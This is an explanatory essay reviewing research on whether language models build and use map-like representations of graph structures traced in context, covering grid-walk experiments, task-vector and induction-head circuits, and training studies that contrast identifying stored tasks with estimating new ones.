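Lepori and colleagues call a representation deployable for a context if it helps cause the model's response to that context, and inert for that context otherwise. It is flexibly deployable if the model can also use it in contexts other than the one that produced it. The same grid could therefore be deployable while the walk continues and inert once the prompt changes to something else. Moving or removing the map in Llama-3.1-8B changed some of the model's next-word predictions, all of them within the walk.

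A structure that an agent can use for only one task is a weak candidate for a new concept. If a word's meaning is its role in thinking and deciding, a word whose only role is to help pick the next word in one sequence has very little meaning, and a list of word pairs could do the same job. A child who can recite the number words in order but can't hand over three sweets when asked has learned a sequence, but few people would say that the child understands "three". The same applies to awareness growth, since someone who realizes that a film might be a drama can use that thought in more than one decision.

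### A short delay before the answer

Lepori and colleagues first tested next-word prediction with two slightly different prompts. They used instruction-tuned models: Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. In the first prompt, the walk formed the start of the model's own reply, and the model only had to continue it. In the second, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to write an answer marker and then the next word, so a few formatting tokens separated the end of the walk from the prediction.

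For each model and graph, the experiments used the text length, between 100 and 1,600 words, at which the representations best matched the graph, and tried 1,000 placements of the words. The models reliably predicted a valid next word when the walk continued directly, but struggled when the formatting tokens intervened. Using 1,500 words in every case didn't help.

The map was about equally good in both versions, and if anything slightly better in the one where the models did worse. A poor map therefore can't explain the worse performance. The similarity is expected, because a model computes the vectors for the walk from the text up to that point, so formatting tokens that come later can't affect them.

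Copying explains the failure well. When the walk continues directly, the current token is "milk", and an induction circuit can find what followed "milk" earlier. After the delay, the current token is a formatting token that no word of the walk has followed. The model must first retrieve the last word of the walk, a step the simple circuit lacks, and then look up that word's successors. A model with a usable map would also need to retrieve the last word, so the result shows that the ability is fragile but not whether it relies on copying or a map.

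### Two steps down the grid

The second experiment, which Lepori and colleagues call adaptive world modelling, asks for something other than the next word. After the walk come a few examples of a rule that links positions on the grid, and the model has to apply the rule to a new word. On the grid of sixteen words used throughout, with the rule "two steps down", a prompt would contain:

```
Walk       apple, bird, milk, sand, sun, plane, opera, ...
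Examples   apple → car
           house → plane
           rock  → code
           bird  → egg
           sand  → mango
           math  → phone
Question   milk  → ?
```

The answer is "opera". The prompt doesn't describe the grid or the rule, and the walk never steps directly from "milk" to "opera". The walks on this grid had 100 to 850 words, depending on the model.

The open models did poorly. Their best results were on the four-by-four grid, where they reached about 40% for both the two-step rule and a one-step rule that links each word to the one directly below it. Putting the whole prompt in the user's message made little difference to Gemma 3 27B's results.

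Guessing accounts for much of that 40%. Under the one-step rule, the answer is always a neighbour of the word in question, so a model can pick one of the neighbours it has seen in the walk. Lepori and colleagues calculated how often this would succeed:

| Graph | Accuracy from guessing a neighbour |
|---|---|
| Line of 16 words | 53.3% |
| Line of 25 words | 52.1% |
| Four-by-four grid | 33.3% |
| Five-by-five grid | 31.2% |

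Twelve words on the four-by-four grid have a word below them. Two of the twelve have two neighbours, six have three and four have four, so someone guessing a neighbour at random would get 2/2 + 6/3 + 4/4 = 4 of the 12 right on average, or 33%. A guesser who also skipped neighbours that had already appeared as answers in the ten examples would score about 59%, by a similar calculation. The models scored 40%, which suggests that they made little use of the examples.

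Matsutani and colleagues point out a different shortcut for the two-step rule. Six examples and the question use up thirteen of the sixteen words, and under this rule no word on the grid is both a question and an answer. In the prompt above, that leaves "opera", "box" and "sun", so a model that only eliminated used words would be right a third of the time. Chaining together two familiar steps wouldn't improve on this, because all three words are two steps from "milk". There are two routes each to "box" and "sun", which lie diagonally, and only one to "opera". To choose "opera", the model has to work out that the rule follows a straight line.

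A model could have a usable representation of the layout and still fail because it can't infer the rule from six or ten examples. To check this, Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with a list of the words and their coordinates. Accuracy was usually much higher, and some of the models exceeded 75% on the four-by-four grid. So some of these models can learn the rule from the examples when they are given the layout.

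The check is easy to pass, though, because with coordinates in the prompt, "two steps down" becomes adding two to a number, which models do constantly in training. Working out the same rule from the positions of vectors in a map is a different problem, and a model that passes the check might still fail at it, even with a perfect map.

Lepori and colleagues also compared the representations of the same words in the last part of the walk and in the examples. The normalized Dirichlet energy was higher in the examples, which means the words there fit the grid less well. They conclude that the models didn't carry the map over to the new task.

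Neighbour mixing alone would produce this fading. In the examples, "plane" follows either a label or the word "house", which is two steps away on the map, so a previous-token head no longer mixes in a neighbour. Each word also appears only once or twice in the examples, so its average representation is noisier. The fading is therefore good evidence that the layout depends on the surrounding text, but weaker evidence that the model was unable to use the map.

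### Task representations that form just in time

The fading may also reflect a general tendency of language models. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, studied simpler tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, in Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. They showed each model several question-and-answer examples and examined at which tokens it represented the task.

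The answer depended on what counted as a representation. After one complete example in the prompt, classifiers could identify which of 14 tasks the model was doing from almost any formatting token. A stricter test copied the vector at one token into a prompt with no examples and checked whether the model then did the task. This generally worked only for the token immediately before the answer. Vectors from the other formatting tokens restored almost none of the model's performance on most tasks, even though classifiers could identify the task from them.

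The vectors that did transfer were also limited. When a prompt asked for several different tasks in a row, the vector from the token before the answer restored only the first task. For two counting tasks, vectors taken after 32 examples restored less than half of the model's usual accuracy, perhaps because the model has to keep track of intermediate results to count. Li and colleagues describe a lasting but inert sensitivity to the task, alongside an active representation that the model builds when needed.

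By analogy, the model could hold the grid from the walk without having put it into a form it can use when it answers. On this view, it is ordinary for much of what a model represents to be inert, and the grid isn't a special case. The analogy is limited because opposites and translations are familiar from training and a grid of arbitrary words is not. Li and colleagues also changed one token at one layer at a time, which can miss information spread over many positions.

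### Models that reason before answering

A model might represent the grid in its written reasoning instead of in the geometry of its vectors. Lepori and colleagues therefore gave the task to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each walk was 1,500 words long, so each possible step on the four-by-four grid occurred about 31 times, which is enough for a person to reconstruct the grid exactly with pencil and paper.

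Some of these models did well on lines under both the one-step and two-step rules, but accuracy dropped sharply on grids. Most of the models could predict the next word of a walk, and they did this especially well on grids. When Lepori and colleagues stated the layout explicitly, both Gemini models reached the maximum score, so they were able to infer and apply the rule.

Since the representations of these models are not public, Lepori and colleagues asked the Gemini models to describe the structure behind a walk. A description passed if it mentioned a grid of the right size, even if it put the words in the wrong places. The models usually passed. Telling them the size of the grid, and that the examples linked positions on it, improved their accuracy on the task but did not make it perfect. Written reasoning did not guarantee success either. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning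 often made it worse, but turning reasoning off in Flash sometimes made it much better.

These results are dated. All four models are from 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

### Demonstrations on other grids

Perhaps the models treated the walk and the examples as separate puzzles, since only the shared words connect them. Lepori and colleagues tried to rule this out by putting three rounds in the same prompt, each with a walk and examples, all on one five-by-five grid with the words in the same places. The models still performed poorly.

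Matsutani and colleagues (September 2026) tried a stronger version of this idea. Each of their demonstrations was a complete worked problem, with a new walk, new examples of the two-step rule and an answer. Each demonstration put the words in different places, so a model couldn't reuse an earlier answer. They scored only the words on the grid and used short walks of 48 to 80 words. With up to 32 demonstrations, accuracy improved for nine models from seven families, including Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 4. It improved even when the demonstrations used graphs shaped differently from the one in the final question.

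For the small models, much of the improvement came from learning the elimination shortcut. Shuffling the words of the final walk destroys all information about the grid, but the Qwen3 models did almost as well with a shuffled walk as with a real one. Their accuracy among the three words left after elimination exceeded the 33% expected from guessing, so elimination doesn't fully explain their performance.

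Newer commercial models did better, and shuffling the walk clearly hurt their performance. Matsutani and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, with reasoning turned off or set to low and replies limited to 16 tokens. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% with 32 demonstrations. Since it had no room to write the grid out, it must have worked out the answer internally, from a walk in which each link of the four-by-four grid appears only two or three times on average. This is the best evidence so far that a model can use a structure from its context for a new task, though it doesn't show that the model used an internal map, because researchers can't inspect its representations.

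In the open models, demonstrations didn't improve the map. A probe recovered the graph about as well with no demonstrations as with 32, and the normalized energy of the walk stayed about the same. The demonstrations did change which directions held the graph, so a probe trained on prompts with demonstrations did poorly on prompts without them. The words in the examples also came to fit the graph better, reversing the fading that Lepori and colleagues had seen.

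Matsutani and colleagues argue that the models use the map more when they have demonstrations. With demonstrations, removing the graph directions did more damage relative to a random change of the same size in all 15 combinations of model and graph, significantly so in 12. But this comparison depends on both changes, as three of their results on the four-by-four grid illustrate:

| Model | Demonstrations | Loss from removing graph directions | Loss from random change |
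|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 0.117 | 0.221 |
| | 16 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 0.129 | 0.124 |
| | 16 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0 | 0.023 | 0.102 |
| | 16 | 0.026 | 0.039 |

The losses are reductions in the log-probability of the correct answer, so a loss of 0.1 means its probability falls by about a tenth. With 16 demonstrations, the random change caused smaller losses in all 15 combinations, while removing the graph directions caused larger losses in only eight. Much of the shift therefore comes from the models becoming more robust to random changes. The models could also be using the map more, but the direct effect of removing it remained small.

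### Relations stated in words

Small models can use a new structure to answer questions when the prompt states it in sentences. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 open models, with up to about 70 billion parameters, short prompts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". Models with more than about ten billion parameters could answer questions about relations the prompt hadn't stated, such as who Carol's grandmother is. They did equally well when the names were random three-letter strings, so they weren't relying on familiar names.

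In one experiment on how the models stored these relations, Qin and colleagues replaced the vector for "Beth" with the vector for "Eve" from another prompt, where Eve was Daisy's daughter. The models then treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, which means that they represented a person's place in the family separately from the name.

A second experiment tested whether the models gave each person a position on a map. It used two prompts that differed only in the first relation, with Beth as Alice's daughter in the first prompt and her mother in the second. In both, Carol was Beth's daughter. If the models had worked out Carol's position relative to Alice while reading, it would have been "granddaughter" in the first prompt and "sister" in the second. Moving the later vectors from the second prompt into the first would then have changed the models' answer to "sister". In most cases,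 the answer was still "granddaughter". The models had stored the two links separately and combined them only when a question required it, although in some family-tree tests the answers shifted towards the other prompt.

This weakens a natural assumption in the debate over graph tracing, that a model needs a map of a structure to use it. The models that reasoned successfully about families relied mostly on pairs of links and didn't need a map-like layout. But the prompts were much easier than a walk. They had only three people and two stated links, and the models knew the logic of the relations from training. These results therefore don't show that a model could combine links it had to extract from hundreds of unlabelled words.

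### What people do with a structure they have only traced

Many touch typists would find it hard to draw the keyboard from memory, though they can hit every key without looking. If people also fail to use a structure for another task after learning it by tracing it, the models' failure is weaker evidence that they lack a new concept.

The human evidence is mixed. None of the people Garvert and colleagues scanned had noticed the structure that their brain responses reflected, although a separate group showed signs of implicit knowledge in their behaviour. Most of these participants might well have been baffled if asked which object was two steps from another.

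*Humans can navigate complex graph structures acquired during latent learning* (Rmus, Ritz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could use what they had seen. The 77 participants watched pairs of objects, each pair for one second, drawn in random order from a hidden graph with 12 objects and 16 links. Each pair appeared 44 times, which makes 1,408 objects in all, about as many as there are words in the longest walks. Nobody told the participants there was a graph. Afterwards, they could judge which of two objects was closer to a third, and could arrange the objects in a way that preserved the distances. Some people did much better than others, and they also tended to plan ahead more in a separate game.

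The participants in that study knew that a memory test was coming, which gave them a reason to attend to the pairs. Participants in *Flexible neural representations of abstract structural knowledge in the human entorhinal cortex* had more help, with two days of training on each graph and encouragement from the researchers to invent stories connecting neighbouring pictures. When asked whether one picture could appear between two others, they did far better than chance on both days. People seem to use a traced structure more readily when they expect to need it, and worked demonstrations may give a language model a similar cue.

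## Is the structure drawn from pretraining or built in context?

If a few worked demonstrations can prompt a model to use a grid, it must have learned something in training that makes this possible. It may have learned a stock of structures that includes a grid, or a general procedure for recording whatever order a text has.

Experiments can distinguish a model that draws structures from pretraining from one that builds them in context. If a model relies on a stock of structures learned in pretraining, it should recognize familiar structures after little text but fail on unfamiliar ones, and it should represent a grid in much the same way whichever words occupy it. If it relies on a general procedure for building structures, it should learn more slowly but cope with unfamiliar ones, and its representation of a grid should depend on the words.

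### Training small models on a known set of tasks

Nobody has a list of the structures in Llama-3.1-8B's training text, so researchers train small transformers from scratch on tasks they choose, then test them on tasks that were not in the training set.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used linear regression tasks in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights. The prompt gives up to sixteen examples, each with eight input numbers and a target equal to the weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The model has to predict the next target.

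A model could do this by identifying the task, which means checking the examples against every training task and averaging those tasks' weights, with most influence for the ones that fit best. Or it could estimate the weights from the examples alone. The best method for that is ridge regression, which fits the examples while pulling the weights slightly towards zero. For a single weight and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the estimate is

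$$\hat w=\frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2+\sigma^2}$$

Suppose the training tasks had only the weights 1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and every example has an input of 1 and happens to be free of noise.

| True weight | Method | After one example | After four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in training) | Identify | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Estimate | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 2 (new) | Identify | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Estimate | 1.60 | 1.88 |

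Identifying is faster on a familiar task, but no number of examples will get it to a weight of 2.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the identifying method and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues also gave the model more data without adding tasks. The extra data pushed it towards the identifying method when there were 16,384 tasks or fewer, and towards ridge regression when there were 32,768 or more.

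### Markov chains

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied the question with Markov chains, which are closer to graph tracing because a random walk on a grid is a Markov chain. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated from between 4 and 2,048 tables of transition probabilities over ten states, then tested them on sequences from new tables. To see whether a model relied on its training tables, they checked whether its predictions for a new chain were closer to those tables than to an equal number of freshly drawn ones.

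The error on new chains dropped abruptly at about 64 training chains. Above that number, the models followed the add-one counting rule described earlier and did almost as well on new chains as on familiar ones.

The researchers could also reconstruct a model's training tables from its neurons when it was identifying chains, but not when it was estimating.

| Experiment | Training tasks at which the model switches to estimating |
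|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer, regression | between 16,384 and 32,768 |
| Two-layer transformer, ten-state chains | about 64 |
| The same, four times as wide | about 1,024 |
| The same, two-state chains | more than 2,048 |

The number depends on how easily the network can store the tasks. A wider network can store more, and a two-state chain has only two free parameters to store. We therefore can't extrapolate it to Llama-3.1-8B, which can store far more than these models and was trained on far more varied data.

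The amount of training also matters. With a moderate number of chains, the models switched from identifying to estimating, then slowly returned to identifying as training continued.

### The circuit behind each mode

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* traces the circuits in a similar two-layer model. To find them, the researchers replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the predictions changed.

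The estimating circuit is the statistical induction head described earlier. The identifying circuit, which they call a task recognition head, works differently:

1. The first attention layer copies the preceding state into each position.
2. A feedforward block, which processes each position separately, turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector $\lambda$.
3. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence, which gives a task vector $\varphi_n$.
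4. The second feedforward block, $\psi$, combines the task vector with the current state $s_n$ to predict the next one.

$$\varphi_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i),\qquad \text{prediction}=\psi(s_n,\varphi_n)$$

When the researchers inserted the task vector from a sequence of chain B into a run on chain A, the model predicted according to B's transition table. Results from decoders trained on the task vectors suggest that the vectors hold the probability of each stored chain rather than the transition frequencies.

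The model's behavior changed at about 94 chains and again at about 7,000. Below 94, it learned to identify the chain without ever estimating the transitions. Between 94 and 7,000, it estimated the transitions first and switched to identifying the chain later in training. The researchers extrapolate that above 7,000 it would keep estimating the transitions however long it trained.

The lower switching point depends on which circuit forms first. At 94 chains, some of 64 training runs on the same tables soon formed an induction head, and the rest never did. Slowing the growth of the induction head roughly doubled the lower switching point, and telling the model which chain it was reading raised it about tenfold. The upper point seems to depend on how many tables the second feedforward block can recover from task vectors.

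We can use these circuits to reinterpret Arditi's ablations in Llama-3.1-8B. Both circuits start by copying the preceding state, so removing previous-token heads would damage both. Only the estimating circuit uses induction heads, and removing the top 32 of them cut Llama's accuracy on the grid to about 0.40. This suggests that Llama traces graphs mostly by estimating.

But a task vector can also support estimation. A simplified version of the identifying circuit came close to the best estimate without an induction head when it was trained on many chains and its task vector had at least about 100 numbers, one for each possible step between ten states. A table for sixteen words has 256 entries and Llama's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so Llama has room to work this way too. That might explain some of the accuracy that remained after the ablation.

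### Why training settles on one mode

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, treat training itself as a contest between the two methods. After $N$ training steps, the log-odds for identifying over estimating are

$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the identifying method's error is on the training tasks, and $\Delta K$ is a penalty for its greater complexity. The constants $\gamma$, $\alpha$ and a third inside $\Delta K$ come from fitting the model's behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues' formula for the effect of examples in a prompt has the same form, but here the evidence is training data.

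Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each method's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs. The identifying method needs every training task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks. Early in training, the penalty for complexity dominates and the model uses the estimating method. Later, the identifying method's lower error outweighs the penalty, and the model switches to it. With more tasks the switch comes later, and the delay grows faster than the number of tasks.

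In three kinds of task, the formula's predicted balance between the two methods correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with how close the trained models were to each. Wider networks penalized complexity less, which agrees with the higher switching point in the wider Markov-chain model. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they chose settings where two methods explain nearly all the behaviour.

In these experiments all the training tasks are about equally common, unlike in ordinary text, where the calendar order of the days appears constantly and a particular grid of apple, milk and sand has probably never appeared. A language model would plausibly store the calendar and estimate the grid from context. The days-of-the-week experiment fits this, since the calendar circle was present from the start and the new ring formed in other directions as the text went on.

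### Whether a grid has directions of its own

If Llama stored "grid" as a ready structure, we might expect a fixed slot for it, meaning directions that stay the same whichever words are on the grid. jackransome's comparison of runs, in which moving the words changed the directions, counts against this. The measure was the chordal distance between the planes that the first two principal components span in two runs:

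$$d=\sqrt{\sin^2\theta_1+\sin^2\theta_2}$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the angles between the two planes. It is 0 if the planes are the same and $\sqrt2\approx1.414$ if they are completely at right angles, which is almost exactly what two random planes in 4,096 dimensions would give. There were ten runs in each of three conditions:

| Words | Places on the grid | Planes in different runs |
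|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | very similar |
| Same | Shuffled | barely aligned |
| New | Shuffled | almost unrelated |

As explained earlier, neighbour mixing accounts for the middle row. It also predicts a small difference between the last two rows. The averages of sixteen words can differ in only fifteen directions, so shuffling the same words gives a new plane within the same fifteen-dimensional space, where two random planes are about 1.32 apart. New words give a distance close to 1.41.

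The comparison could still miss a fixed slot whose spread is too small to appear in the first two components. Matsutani and colleagues' probe is a better way to look for one. They trained it on 500 walks on the same kind of graph, with varying placements of the words. It learned to map each word's representation to two numbers so that neighbours land close together. On new walks in Qwen3-4B, it put a pair of neighbours closer together than a pair of non-neighbours 78% of the time. The same pair of directions therefore carries information about the graph across placements, which seems to contradict the subspace comparison.

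But mixing would help any pair of directions do this. Each word has a number along a random direction, and mixing adds the average of its neighbours' numbers to it. The neighbours "milk" and "sand" each get a share of the other's number, so the two end up closer together. In the toy model of mixing on the four-by-four grid, the average squared difference between neighbours is about half that between other pairs. Two random directions would then score about 0.66 without any stored grid.

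The experiment's baseline doesn't account for the effect of mixing, because it replaces the model's representations with random numbers, which removes the mixing and gives 0.5. Random directions in the real representations would be a fairer comparison. The gap between 0.66 and 0.78 might come from a modest shared code for grids, or from several rounds of mixing.

The directions that encode the graph also change when the prompt includes demonstrations. As demonstrations were added, the average representation moved almost at right angles to the plane that encoded the graph. If Llama or Qwen has a stored grid, these experiments haven't shown that it occupies a fixed set of directions.

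### A rule-applying circuit that precedes success

Other evidence suggests that models have the machinery for applying a rule before the prompt shows them how to use it. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used three-word patterns of random words. The third word repeats the first under one rule (ABA, as in "lamp river lamp") and the second under the other (ABB). After seeing some examples, the model has to complete a pattern with new words.

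Earlier work found a three-stage circuit for this. Abstraction heads represent the words in each example by their roles (A or B), induction heads predict which role comes next, and retrieval heads fetch the word that fills that role in the current pattern.

Gemma 2-2B got 17% of ABA patterns right with one example and 99% with ten. It relied on mostly the same heads throughout. The leading induction head's measured effect on the answer grew about eightfold for the ABB rule, from 0.9 with one example to 7.4 with ten. Llama-3.1-8B behaved similarly, but the ranking of heads changed more in Qwen3-4B. *Latent Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports the same kind of strengthening on a different task. It also reports that the circuit is much weaker and noisier in a 2-billion-parameter model than in a 27-billion-parameter one.

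The eightfold growth is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Wessel measured the heads only on prompts that the model answered correctly. When the prompt has only one example, this excludes most of Gemma's ABA prompts. The scores show that the circuit operates when the model succeeds, but not that it operates weakly when the model fails.

The patching experiments don't have this problem. Wessel gave the models the two words of an unfinished pattern, with no examples, and replaced the outputs of certain heads with the outputs the same heads produced on a ten-example prompt ending in those two words. The table gives accuracy on the ABA rule.

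| Heads replaced | Gemma 2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Random heads | 0.5% | 5% | 0% |
| Retrieval heads | 17.5% | 48% | 15.5% |
| Induction heads | 31% | 35.5% | 6.5% |
| Induction heads, from a prompt with different words | 23% | 38.5% | 1% |
| Induction and retrieval heads | 56% | 72% | 44% |

A prompt with no examples doesn't indicate which rule applies, so the starting accuracy of about 1% is not a failure of reasoning. The patch supplies that information. Given the same two words, the model repeated the first when patched from an ABA prompt and the second when patched from an ABB prompt.

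The rise from 1% to 56% mixes two effects. The retrieval heads' outputs in the ten-example run already contain the answer, so copying them into another run can carry the answer over. Copying these outputs alone gave 48% in Llama. The row with different words is a cleaner test because the original prompt's answer doesn't occur in the new prompt. Llama still reached 38.5%, so its later heads must have taken a rule and applied it to the new words without an example. The effect was smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Qwen for this rule, though Qwen did better with ABB.

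Wessel also summed the average outputs of 29 heads into one vector per rule and added it to prompts with no examples. At its natural size, the vector raised Gemma's accuracy on ABA from 1% to only 2%. At 25 times that size, it raised accuracy to 86%, and removing the retrieval heads cut this to 13%. Kowalyshyn and colleagues' grid-minus-ring vector also had to be several times its natural size to have much effect. Such large additions show that later parts of the model can respond to the signal, but they are weaker evidence that the model normally relies on it.

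### An inherited procedure and an assembled structure

Wessel concludes that examples are input to a computation that already exists, rather than instructions for building one. jackransome's comparison suggests that the layout of a grid is new each time. These findings are compatible because training could supply the procedure, while the prompt supplies the particular links that the procedure assembles into a structure.

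Arditi's ablations support this, because the heads that Llama needed for the grid had already stood out on random text with no grid in it, where they do the same job. The prompt supplies the links, such as "sand" following "milk", and neighbour mixing turns them into a layout. jackransome also tried several other graphs, and Llama learned to predict neighbours on them and represented their shapes.

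On this account, the two sides disagree partly because they are describing different parts of the process. Selection describes reasonably well how the model comes to use its copying heads rather than its knowledge of English, but it poorly describes how the model gets the milk–sand link, which could only have come from the prompt.

The division isn't always clean, because a procedure can have built-in assumptions about structure. Todd et al. (2026), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained transformers on sequences of facts about groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, such as the hours on a clock under addition. The symbols' meanings changed with every sequence, so the models couldn't memorize them. The models reached nearly perfect accuracy and could handle groups they hadn't trained on.

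The models did more than copy facts word for word. One head copied the answer to a fact with its two elements swapped, so a model that had read that $a$ combined with $b$ gives $c$ could give the same answer for $b$ combined with $a$. The models also recognized the element that leaves others unchanged, and used group membership to rule out answers. The equivalent in graph tracing would be to assume that links run both ways. A model could learn this assumption in training without learning any particular graph.

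### Whether a general procedure is a very broad prior

Park, Lubana and colleagues point out that identifying and estimating are both Bayesian, but with different priors. The prior for identifying covers only the training tasks, while the prior for estimating is spread continuously over all possible tasks. Raventós and colleagues call estimation "non-Bayesian" because it isn't the best method for the tasks the model trained on. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the useful question is therefore under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian.

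Estimating a transition table can be described mathematically as selecting it from a much longer list, but no network could store that list, because a ten-state chain has 90 free parameters that can each vary continuously. "Selected" would then mean only that the procedure could have produced the table, as in the argument from fixed weights. The claim that the model stores particular structures is stronger and more interesting, and researchers can test it, as they did by reconstructing tables from neurons.

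The breadth of a prior also affects how fast a learner improves. A learner that already had grids among its hypotheses would start to favour a grid within about 30 steps. The counting rule, applied to the sixteen words on the grid, would give valid next words roughly these probabilities:

| Words read | 100 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-following accuracy | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

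Llama-3.1-8B reaches 0.90 after about 1,000 words. At that point it is slightly ahead of a learner with no prior knowledge of grids, but it is much slower than one that expects grids. This suggests that if Llama has a stored grid, it makes little use of it here.

The comparison is rough. The counting rule is restricted from the start to the sixteen words in use. If it spread its prior evenly over Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, its accuracy would still be below 0.01 after 1,400 words, so Llama's implicit prior can't be that broad. The rule's accuracy also rises quickly at first, while Llama's rises slowly and then steeply. And an inefficient circuit could make a learner with a narrow prior look like one with a broad prior.

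Small transformers could provide a better comparison for Llama. Experimenters could train one set only on walks over four-by-four grids, with the words rearranged each time, and another on walks over randomly shaped graphs with the same number of links. Only the first set's training would reward learning what grids have in common. If Llama's learning curve differed as little between a grid and a rewired graph as the second set's did, that would be more direct evidence against a grid stored from pretraining than Llama's learning speed on the grid alone.
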